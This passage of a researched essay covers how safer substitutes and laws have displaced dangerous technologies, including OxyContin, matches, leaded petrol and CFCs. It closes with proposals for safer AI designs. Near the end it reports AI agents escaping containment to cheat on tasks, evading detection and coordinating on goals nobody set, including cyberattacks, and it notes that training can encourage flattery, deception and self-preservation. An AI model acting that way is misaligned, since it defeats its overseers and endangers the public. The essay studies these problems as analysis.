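A later trial, HAPIN, removed most of the obstacles to use. It gave about 1,600 pregnant women in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda a gas stove and free fuel for 18 months, and compared them with a similar number who cooked as before. The women almost stopped using their old stoves, and their typical exposure to fine particles was about two-thirds lower than the comparison group's. Yet their babies weighed only about 20 grams more on average, a difference that chance could explain, and the trial found no clear reduction in severe pneumonia among infants.

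The trial may have missed benefits of gas, because the women received their stoves partway through pregnancy and the trial was too short to detect diseases that take decades to develop. But poor use can't be the whole explanation for disappointing stove trials, because in this one smoke fell substantially and infants' health still did not improve as expected.

### The new OxyContin

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. Each pill contains a large dose that the body absorbs over 12 hours. People who wanted a high could crush the original pill and swallow, snort or inject the whole dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one.

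The new OxyContin pill relieved pain as well as the old one, so it was a full replacement for patients who took it as prescribed, but it lacked the feature wanted by people who crushed their pills. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, heroin deaths in the United States rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little for a decade.

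Two trends that coincide are weak evidence that one caused the other, especially when states were also tightening their controls on painkillers. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states. Before the change, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people to heroin, deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

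Before 2010, heroin death rates were about the same, and followed the same trend, in states with high and low misuse. Afterwards, they rose more in the states with high misuse. Each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 to 3.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, depending on what else the researchers took into account. Their estimates imply that the new pill caused up to 80 percent of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

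Deaths from prescription opioids may have fallen somewhat, but Alpert and colleagues found no change in total overdose deaths. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) looked for the date when the trends changed. They found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. They concluded that for each opioid death the reformulated pill prevented, there was one more heroin death.

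Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017 and found that the harm grew over time, despite supporters' hopes that the new pill would lead to fewer new addictions. Deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs, which are much stronger than heroin, began to rise faster in the more exposed states in 2013. Cocaine deaths followed, mostly where fentanyl was also present. First-time admissions to heroin treatment also rose faster in those states.

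The researchers argue that former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, and that dealers met the new demand with cheap fentanyl, which they also mixed into other drugs. They estimate that by 2017 the change of pill was causing 11.6 extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 38,000 deaths nationwide. To get this figure, they had to estimate what would have happened if nobody in the country had misused OxyContin. Because every state had some misuse, they warn that this estimate may extrapolate too far beyond the data.

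### Other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths

Some researchers point out that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths had risen slowly since 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain the sudden acceleration. The review *Opioids and Chronic Pain* puts more emphasis on the closure of "pill mills", clinics that supplied painkillers with little medical supervision, and treats the new OxyContin as a possible further cause. The link between OxyContin and heroin remained when Alpert and colleagues left out Florida, which had the best-known crackdown on pill mills.

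A more serious objection is that people who misused OxyContin could easily get other pills. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments…* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the pills shipped to West Virginia were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone, another opioid. Total shipments peaked in the third quarter of 2011, a year after the new OxyContin arrived. A model in which the pattern of deaths changed soon after that peak fitted the state's records better than a model in which it changed soon after the new pill's arrival.

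But the result depends on the measure of supply. When Lundstrom and colleagues counted the strength of the drugs instead of the number of pills, the peak moved to late 2012, and the model fitted worse than the one based on the new OxyContin. The study also covers a single state with no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't establish cause.

They also cite Zhang and Guth, who found that most OxyContin users moved to generic oxycodone and that heroin deaths were highest in states where generic oxycodone had been common. This is a good reason to doubt the 80 percent figure. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the new pill's role in those deaths altogether, because Alpert and colleagues found that earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not.

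The new OxyContin therefore probably moved a substantial number of people to heroin, though nobody knows how many. Even if shrinking supplies of other painkillers mattered more, many people still lost a dangerous drug they depended on while heroin, which was worse, was cheap and easy to find.

### Driving faster in a safer car

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules could fail even if everyone used the equipment as intended. The United States had recently required new cars to have seat belts, padded interiors and steering columns that absorbed the force of a crash. If a crash is less likely to kill a driver, she has less reason to avoid one, so she may drive faster or pay less attention, an effect called risk compensation.

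Suppose the equipment cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent, and drivers respond by taking risks that cause 10 percent more crashes. Driver deaths still fall by 12 percent, because 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. Crashes would have to rise by 25 percent to cancel the benefit to drivers. But a padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians, so if crashes involving them rise by 10 percent, pedestrian deaths rise by about 10 percent.

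Risk compensation is worst when a product protects its user and the danger falls on other people. Drivers who speed up get to their destinations sooner in return for the added risk, but they also endanger pedestrians, who get no benefit. Similarly, in some models of competition between AI developers, making safety easier to achieve leads developers to move faster.

Peltzman used trends from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died on the roads without the rules, and compared the prediction with actual deaths up to 1972. Total deaths were about as high as he had predicted. His figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal crashes.

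The prediction is the weak point, because small changes in the assumed trend can determine whether the estimate shows several years of saved lives or none. Robert Crandall and John Graham used a longer run of data in 1984 and found that the rules had saved many lives, even after allowing for some extra danger to pedestrians and cyclists. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that made seat belts compulsory at different times. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and found no significant evidence that drivers had become more careless.

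People seem to compensate more for safety features that they can feel while driving. Drivers notice better brakes every time they use them, whereas they may never think about a safer steering column. In Munich, researchers compared taxis with anti-lock brakes to otherwise similar taxis from the same company without them. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and followed other cars more closely. Overall, the evidence suggests that risk compensation usually cancels part of a safety benefit and only occasionally all of it.

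### The miners' safety lamp

People often cite the miners' safety lamp as a case where risk compensation cancelled the whole benefit. Miners worked by candlelight, and the flames could ignite methane seeping from the coal. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy surrounded a lamp's flame with fine wire gauze. The gauze absorbed so much heat that the flame could not pass through it and ignite the gas outside.

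A British parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that 447 people had died in mining accidents in Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the safety lamp was introduced, and 538 in the 18 years after. The committee attributed the increase to growth in coal production and to mine owners using the lamp to open seams so full of gas that nobody had dared to work them before.

The second part of that explanation is believable, because owners had an obvious reason to mine coal they could not reach before, and people who knew the mines described them doing it. The evidence that mining became more dangerous for each miner is much weaker. Deaths rose by 20 percent, but the historian Michael Flinn estimated that the region's coal output grew from about 4.5 million tons in 1800 to about 7 million in 1830. Deaths per ton may therefore have stayed level or fallen slightly.

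Accident records were also patchy in the early years, so better reporting could account for part of the rise. Some deaths in mines with safety lamps also had causes other than greater risk-taking. Early lamps gave so little light that some miners opened them or went back to candles, and a strong draught could blow the flame through the gauze.

The lamp probably did lead to more mining in dangerous places, but the figures don't show that it caused more deaths than it prevented. The extra risk of explosions fell mostly on the miners, although the mine owners chose which seams to open and earned the profit.

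### Working out the net benefit

These effects can be combined in one formula. Let *R* be the amount of incumbent use that the substitute displaces, and *A* the new use, meaning use of the substitute that replaces nothing. Let *x* be the harm from each unit of the incumbent, *y* the harm from each unit of the substitute, and *K* the harm from any added risk-taking. Then

net benefit = *R*(*x* − *y*) − *Ay* − *K*

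*y* has to reflect the harm of the substitute as people actually use it. A laboratory figure can be too low because people misuse the product, or because some of its harm is still unknown, as with the refrigerants later found to damage the ozone layer. For people who leave the incumbent for a third product, *y* is the harm of that product. If the third product is heroin, *x* − *y* is negative, and each person who switches adds to the harm.

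Suppose a weedkiller does 100 dollars of damage to a river for every hectare farmers spray. A new one does 30 dollars of damage per hectare in tests, and farmers use it on 1,000 hectares. In theory, it prevents 70,000 dollars of damage.

In practice, the new weedkiller is weaker, so farmers apply more of it and the damage is 50 dollars per hectare. Farmers had used the old weedkiller on only 700 of the 1,000 hectares and weeded the other 300 by hand. Because they believe the new product is harmless, they also stop maintaining the strips of grass that keep chemicals out of the river, which adds 10,000 dollars of damage.

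| Effect | Calculation | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced use | 700 × (100 − 50) | $35,000 |
| New use | 300 × 50 | −$15,000 |
| Added risk-taking | | −$10,000 |
| Net benefit | | $10,000 |

The new weedkiller still helps the river, but only one-seventh as much as the tests suggested. It replaced the old product on 700 of the 1,000 hectares, so the displacement coefficient is 0.7. If the coefficient were below 0.6, the river would be worse off than before, even though the new weedkiller does half as much damage per hectare as the old one.

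## When the law has to finish the change

Even when a substitute is safer in use, many customers may stay with the dangerous technology, because few buyers will pay extra to spare other people harm. A law can require those customers to switch, and its cost depends heavily on whether a substitute exists.

Suppose having matches is worth 5 dollars a year to a household. Dangerous matches cost it 50 cents a year, and making them does 30 cents' worth of harm to factory workers. If no other matches exist, a ban costs the household 4.50 dollars of value to prevent 30 cents of harm. Once somebody sells safe matches for 60 cents a year, the ban costs the household only 10 cents and prevents the same harm, so it is now worthwhile. Demski's argument about AI laboratories has the same form, with a laboratory's decision to stop in place of the ban.

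The ban, in turn, helps the substitute. While the dangerous match is legal, a manufacturer that switches alone has to charge more than its rivals. After the ban, its rivals face the same costs.

### Matches and phossy jaw

White phosphorus was the active ingredient of most matches from the 1840s to the 1910s, according to Wikipedia's *Phossy jaw*. A match tipped with it lights on almost any rough surface. Factory workers dipped wooden splints into a heated phosphorus mixture, dried them in a hot room and breathed the vapour. Some developed phossy jaw, in which the jawbone begins to die. About 1 percent of workers were affected, according to the University of Manchester's *Match girls were trailblazers for workers' rights, argues researcher*. Fischer describes Zurich case records from 1867 to 1889 in which symptoms began about five years after a patient started the work. As many as 40 percent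 of patients died, and surgeons treated others by removing part or all of the jaw.

Swedish manufacturers were selling a safer match by the 1850s. It used red phosphorus, which does not cause the disease, and they put this on the side of the box instead of on the match. Both kinds of match then stayed on sale for about half a century.

Buyers had little reason to give up white phosphorus matches. Safety matches cost more and lit only on their own box, and the disease caused by white phosphorus struck factory workers whom buyers never met. White phosphorus matches also put households at some risk, since they could catch fire by accident and children sometimes ate them, but this did not outweigh their lower price and convenience.

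The Salvation Army appealed to conscience to promote safer matches. In 1891 it opened a London factory that made red phosphorus matches and paid about twice the usual wages, and it campaigned for local shops to stock no others. The factory lasted about ten years before Bryant and May, the leading British match company, took it over.

Britain also tried to make the dangerous match safer to produce. Its factory rules, which included a medical and dental register, irritated both manufacturers and workers. Cases of phosphorus necrosis kept appearing, and *Phosphorus Necrosis in Manufacture of Fireworks* concludes that prohibition seemed the only solution left.

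Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, when the main replacement still had to be struck on its own box. France, Britain and the United States acted only after a better replacement appeared. In 1898 two French chemists, Sévène and Cahen, patented a match made with phosphorus sesquisulfide, which could be struck anywhere and did not cause phossy jaw. Bryant and May bought rights to the patent in 1900, according to the *Chronology of the global match industry*, and announced the next year that it would stop using white phosphorus. When the British ban took effect on 1 January 1910, the country's biggest match company had little to lose from it.

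In 1906 seven countries signed a treaty at Berne that prohibited making, importing or selling white phosphorus matches. Without the import ban, a country that closed its own factories would have lost their customers to foreign ones. Other countries joined slowly. Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, a Dutch government record of the treaty, shows that Canada joined in 1914, Belgium in 1922 and Argentina in 1936.

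The United States did not sign. Alice Hamilton, a pioneer of industrial medicine, recalled that medical men had assured her that American factories were too clean for phossy jaw (reprinted in Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell*, 2017). Then John Andrews, a campaigner for labour laws, showed her his report on more than 150 cases.

The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on the harmless match, so a ban would have given it control of the market. President Taft publicly asked Diamond to give up the patent, and it did in January 1911. The following year Congress passed *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912). The tax was 2 cents per hundred matches, or 10 cents on a box of 500, which was enough to end the trade. Congress used a tax because it doubted its power to ban manufacturing within a state.

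The table saw rule faced the same objection a century later because of SawStop's patents. Diamond gave up its patent before Congress voted, whereas SawStop's offer to share depended on the rule passing. Diamond and Bryant and May also already led the match trade and could sell the new match to their old customers. The established saw makers did not own SawStop's design, so they had much more reason to oppose the rule.

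### Leaded petrol

In the 1920s oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol as a cheap way to raise its octane rating, which measures how well a fuel resists knocking, or igniting at the wrong moment in the engine. The lead came out in the exhaust, and even low doses of lead damage children's brains.

The law created the American market for the substitute, unleaded petrol. New limits on exhaust fumes led carmakers to fit catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust but stop working if lead coats them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required larger filling stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974, and most new cars needed it from the 1975 model year. Leaded petrol should have disappeared as old cars wore out.

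Many drivers put leaded fuel in the new cars anyway. It was several cents a gallon cheaper and often had a higher octane rating. Carmakers had made the filler opening too narrow for a leaded pump's nozzle, but a driver could widen the hole or use a funnel. Government surveys in the early 1980s found that roughly one in seven cars built for unleaded fuel was running on leaded. With a price difference of 7 cents, someone who bought 600 gallons a year saved 42 dollars. But the lead ruined the car's catalytic converter, so the car also emitted several times more of the other pollutants, and the people who breathed them were mostly not the driver.

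Leaded petrol stayed in use because it was slightly cheaper, even when every large filling station sold unleaded and most new cars required it. EPA, which had begun a phase-down of lead in 1973, responded by reducing the amount allowed in leaded petrol. From late 1982 it limited refineries to an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. It cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986.

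Refineries could trade the right to use lead. Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol a year under the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, so each may use 110 tonnes of lead. The first has modern equipment and needs only 80 tonnes, while the second would need 140. The first can sell credits for its spare 30 tonnes to the second. The total stays at 220 tonnes, but the second refinery gets time to rebuild and the first earns money for using less lead than the law allows. From 1985 refineries could also bank credits for later use, which rewarded them for cutting lead early. Newell and Rogers, in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, count the programme among the great successes of modern environmental policy.

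The limits also removed the reason leaded petrol was cheap. With only 0.1 grams of lead per gallon, a refinery had to get most of its octane from the costly processing used for unleaded fuel. EPA estimated in 1985 that the tighter limits would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and prevent several times that much damage to health and vehicles.

By 1988 the amount of lead in American petrol had fallen to less than 1 percent of its 1970 peak, according to the Federal Register (1996). A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996, when little leaded petrol remained, mostly in rural areas.

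Small aircraft still use leaded petrol. Many of their piston engines need a very high octane rating, and for decades no unleaded fuel could safely replace leaded in all of them. Using the wrong fuel is more dangerous in an aeroplane than in a car because engine trouble may cause a crash. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports that federal programmes aim to end the use of leaded aviation petrol in the United States by the end of 2030. Aircraft burn far less petrol than cars, which also made the problem less urgent. But the contrast with cars suggests that knowing about the harm was not enough to bring a ban without a workable substitute.

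### CFCs as the safe refrigerant

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who discovered that lead stops engine knock, also helped invent the first CFCs, or chlorofluorocarbons. Refrigerators of the 1920s cooled food with ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide. Edelmann explains in *The Life and Legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr* that these gases were poisonous, flammable or explosive, and that a small leak could kill. Kegel, McNally and Pope (1929) noted in *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators* that medical textbooks barely mentioned this poisoning, because it had been very rare before home refrigerators spread.

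General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Midgley for a gas that would neither poison people nor explode. CFCs did neither, and they were cheap and cooled well. They were the kind of substitute that buyers adopt without a law, since *U* and *H* were both positive for the buyer. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronic parts.

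CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe indoors but also lets them survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that sunlight there would break CFCs apart and release chlorine. According to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013), a single chlorine atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

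Spray cans used about 70 percent of CFCs at the time. A pump or a different gas could replace the CFCs at little or no extra cost, so public worry was enough to start the switch. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed before the United States banned most such uses in 1978. But CFC use in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam kept growing. By 1986, DuPont, the largest producer, acknowledged that world production was back to its mid-1970s level.

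### From the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol

DuPont had spent about 70 million dollars in the second half of the 1970s on research into substitutes for CFCs, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. The best candidates were close relatives of CFCs: HCFCs, which contain less chlorine, and HFCs, which contain none. Chemists had known of some since the 1930s, but nobody could yet make most of them cheaply in bulk, and they needed years of toxicity testing.

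Substitutes for CFCs would also cost more, with estimates ranging from two to ten times the price. In 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict more uses of CFCs, but the threat of regulation soon faded, and DuPont and the other producers stopped most of their research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

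British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments began to consider regulation again. DuPont revived its research and in September 1986 announced its support for an international limit on emissions. The company pointed out that neither the market nor regulators had provided an incentive to sell the substitutes, and estimated that they could be available in volume about five years after such an incentive existed.

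Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by the late 1990s. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a company could not escape the limits by moving production abroad. A scientific panel reported in March 1988 that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the 50 percent cut into a full phase-out.

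The price of the substitutes mattered less than one might expect. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs. If the replacement costs ten times as much, the refrigerator's price rises by $9, or less than 2 percent. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, find that such small increases helped weaken resistance from the industries that used CFCs, but they conclude that a world market for the more expensive chemicals depended on government intervention.

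### The dispute over DuPont's substitutes

In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke argues that having possible substitutes made the politics of the treaty much easier, while the threat of regulation also encouraged the search for them. He points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. Some accounts go further and hold that the treaty was easy because substitutes were ready. A stronger version claims that DuPont had a secret breakthrough and supported regulation to beat its European rivals.

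Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects the idea that viable substitutes came before the regulations. In a reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he argues that all the crucial advances came after governments had decided on the 50 percent cut. During the negotiations, DuPont and other American producers protested that the alternatives were unproven. Parson traces the story of the secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper that relied on interviews with executives of ICI, a British competitor.

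In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested the timing by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules each year. Experts considered these molecules the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared the counts with those for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Mentions of the substitutes were few and roughly flat before 1987. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent relative to the comparison group. When she built that group differently, the increases were 135 and 180 percent.

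Dugoua found that patents climbed gradually after the treaty and that the increase became statistically significant only in 1989, as one would expect if the research was new. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would probably have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market.

Dugoua's results are strong evidence against a hidden breakthrough. They measure the treaty's effect less precisely, because the ozone hole, the panel of March 1988 and DuPont's announcement all came within a few years of it. Public pressure might explain part of the rise, but she found a similar increase for molecules that did not go into consumer products. Patent counts also can't show how much an earlier discovery mattered. One 1980 patent on HFC-134a may have done more to reassure governments than dozens of later ones on how to use it in a particular compressor.

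Parson and Pielke disagree less than they seem to, because having candidate substitutes is different from having finished products. In 1987 governments had good reason to think that substitutes were possible, but nobody had shown that they would work in most of the machines that needed them. DuPont's motives are harder to settle, because Smith (1998) finds that the company explained itself differently to different audiences. Maxwell and Briscoe note that CFCs had become a barely profitable commodity, while the substitutes promised higher prices and fewer competitors. If profit was the main motive, that is encouraging for the strategy of using a safer technology to replace a dangerous one, because regulators can gain an ally in the industry without first persuading it to share their goals.

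### HCFCs, HFCs and the next harm

The new chemicals had faults of their own, and people knew about some of them early.

| Refrigerant | Main advantage over the previous one | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia, methyl chloride, sulphur dioxide | | Poisoning, fire or explosion |
| CFCs | Neither poisonous in normal use nor flammable | Destroy ozone and warm the climate |
| HCFCs | Destroy much less ozone | Still destroy some, and warm the climate |
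| HFCs | Do not destroy ozone | Warm the climate |

Falkner reports that the chemical companies expanded production of HCFC-22 even though scientists were warning by 1988 that it might soon become unacceptable. In 1990 the US Congress passed a law that would eventually ban it. DuPont had argued that even the possibility of such a ban would discourage investment in substitutes and keep customers on CFCs for longer. The argument served DuPont's own interests, but it was reasonable, because a company may decide not to build a factory if it expects a law to close it in ten years.

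HFCs became the main long-term replacement in car air conditioners and many refrigerators. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced warms it around 10,000 times as much, so the switch reduced warming as well as protecting ozone. But air conditioning has kept spreading, and by the 2000s HFC emissions were growing fast. In Kigali in 2016, governments agreed under the same treaty to cut HFCs by more than 80 percent over the following decades.

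### Did the substitute or the law do the work?

Both kinds of match were on sale for half a century, which is hard to explain if a safer product is enough to displace a dangerous one. CFCs are better evidence that the threat of regulation matters. Companies looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, stopped when that threat receded around 1980, and started again when it returned in 1986, although the chemistry had hardly changed in between.

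But the laws also depended on the available substitutes. Apart from the early bans in Finland and Denmark, governments mostly moved against white phosphorus once there was a safer match that also lit anywhere. Leaded fuel survives in aircraft, where replacing it has been hardest. Falkner adds that companies' technical choices shaped the later ozone rules. The 1987 treaty left out HCFCs, which the industry was counting on, and stricter limits followed as replacements became available. Dugoua describes how a modest but binding cut led companies to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut.

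The evidence therefore suggests that neither the law nor the substitute would have been enough alone, at least to remove an established product completely. Spray cans are a partial exception, since many companies switched before the ban, but there the replacement cost almost nothing. It is less certain how good a substitute has to be before a law can pass, though in 1987 a credible candidate was enough, even though it was several years from the market and several times as expensive. A binding deadline can also lead companies to find substitutes that nobody planned for. Electronics manufacturers learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to make boards that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement solvent.

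These cases may make the combination look easier than it is, because people study them for their success. Unusually few companies produced CFCs. A comment beneath Pielke's essay quotes Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, who counted 38 worldwide and said they could all fit in one room. The table saw rule failed even though the safer saw had been on sale for about 20 years.

A ban also needs enforcement for as long as the old product is cheaper to make. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in foam, had been rising for several years, although production should have ended worldwide in 2010. Researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers had gone back to CFC-11 because it cost less than the legal alternatives. Emissions fell after the authorities cracked down, and the illegal use probably delayed the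 ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

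## The safer kinds of AI on offer

When governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs, they already knew which chemicals were most likely to replace them. Researchers have also proposed several replacements for today's AI agents, each of which removes a different part of an agent's ability to pursue goals by acting.

| Proposal | What it removes | What its supporters expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Acting on its own conclusions | Finding and explaining the best option |
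| AI services | One system with broad, lasting goals | General ability, spread over many limited systems |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Freedom to act outside proven limits | Independent action within those limits |
| Scientist AI | Goals of its own, and training that rewards results in the world | Understanding and prediction |

### Tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell made the best-known early case for tools in a LessWrong post criticizing the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent would find the same route and then drive there. Karnofsky argued that the Institute's worries mostly concerned agents, and that it had neglected the possibility of very powerful tools.

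A person can reject a bad plan only if she understands it well enough to see that it is bad. Most drivers would notice a route that runs through a lake, but few people could spot one dangerous line in a 10,000-line program.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, broadened the idea in 2025. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he assesses systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as AlphaGo, which is superb at one board game, or a bot that bids in auctions. He thinks systems that combine two need much more care, and he would ban building any that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once.

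Aguirre expects tools to provide almost everything people want from AI. Medicine already has talented researchers, he argues, so AI can speed it up by giving them better instruments. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and considers this a real loss. But he does not rely on tools to win customers away from agents, because his plan also limits the computing power that developers may use. The end of white phosphorus matches similarly involved both a ban and a substitute.

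### AI services and mathematical guarantees

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general ability requires a general agent. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each do a limited job with limited time and resources. For a bridge, one service might propose designs, another test whether they would stand, and a third estimate their cost. Engineers would then choose a design. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do almost anything, although no single system would have an aim beyond its own task.

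Guaranteed-safe AI allows a system to act but requires a proof that it will stay within certain limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues described the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a specification, which states what the system must not cause;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or limits the probability that it fails.

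For a warehouse robot, the model might cover its brakes and how fast people walk, and the specification might be that it never hits anyone. The proof could show that the robot always stops in time. If a worker falls off a ladder into its path, moving faster than anyone in the model, the robot may hit him even though the proof is mathematically correct.

Rust's compiler already gives a guarantee of this kind on a small scale. It can do so because using memory after giving it back has an exact definition. Harming a person has no such definition, so Keep The Future Human suggests proving simpler properties, such as that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such properties about short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help them prove them about much larger ones.

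### Why tools may lose to agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will beat tools for two reasons, one of which is that tools have to wait for people. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and an AI system needs three seconds for each. An agent finishes in ten minutes. If a person spends two minutes reading and approving every step, the job takes almost seven hours, nearly all of it paid human time. The tool's owner can save that money by letting it act on its own recommendations, and this may take only a short piece of extra code.

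Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to find out next. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest harmful dose of a substance among 1,000 possible doses. If she can choose each test, she starts in the middle, then tests the middle of whichever half remains, and has the answer after 10 tests. If she only receives results for doses that other people picked at random, she needs about 1,500 results on average before both the lowest harmful dose and the one just below it turn up. An AI system makes similar choices about which data to study and which calculations to spend more time on, so Gwern expected that training it to choose well would make it more intelligent as well as faster.

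One reply to the argument about waiting is that people need not approve every step. If only 10 of the 200 steps are risky enough to need approval, the job takes half an hour instead of seven hours, although the system is then a supervised agent and no longer a tool. Aguirre's proposal suggests another reply, that a government can forbid a product however well it sells. Gwern predicts what a free market will choose, so that argument would not apply under a ban, but the ban would have to stop everyone who could profit from breaking it.

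By late 2026 the market had moved toward agents, much as Gwern predicted. The port of Bun to Rust would have lost most of its speed if a person had approved every edit. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories are still betting on autonomous agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. Many people also use AI that only answers questions or makes predictions, but this has not stopped the growth of agents.

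The claim about learning is harder to judge. Laboratories train agents by rewarding the results of their actions, and the agents have improved quickly. But the laboratories also used more computing power and data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from letting the agents act.

Drexler was partly right. The agents that ported Bun had narrow roles and stopped when the job was done. But they were all copies of one general model, not the variety of specialized systems Drexler expected. Dividing work among agents has not reliably kept them under control. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, reviewed the year's incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). Agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks.

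Gwern predicted that agents would win customers, not that they would be safe, so these incidents do not count against the prediction. But the incidents make a safer design more valuable, at least to the public.

### What Scientist AI learns

Bengio has proposed the most detailed alternative, Scientist AI. He and his colleagues introduced it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. Bengio thinks today's methods can give AI systems unwanted goals in two ways. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which encourages flattery and can encourage deception.

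Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its developers would first label the training data to separate facts from claims, a step they call contextualization. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so on a certain date. Only things like measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running a program would count as facts.

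A numerical example shows the difference this could make. Suppose 70 percent of such products are safe, and that companies call their product safe 99 percent of the time when it is and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. A model that imitates companies learns that they say "safe" about 96 percent of the time. But the probability that the product is safe, given that its maker says so, is only 72 percent:

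(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.72

If the product then passes an independent test that 95 percent of safe products and 20 percent of unsafe ones pass, the probability that it is safe rises to 92 percent.

In many fields, such as politics, the data would consist almost entirely of claims. To practice judging them, the system must always consider during training that somebody may have made a claim because it is true. If many people say that the Earth is flat, a shared false belief explains this better than the Earth being flat.

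In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) expect that facts will usually be better explanations than the alternatives, because a single fact can account for many separate statements. They describe this as an assumption that needs testing. They also list what the labelling must achieve but have no finished method for it, a large gap when the data may include much of the internet.

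### Training that ignores consequences

A system that only predicts could still learn to influence the world. Suppose it publishes a forecast that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money. If developers keep the versions whose published forecasts come true, they may select a system that causes bank failures.

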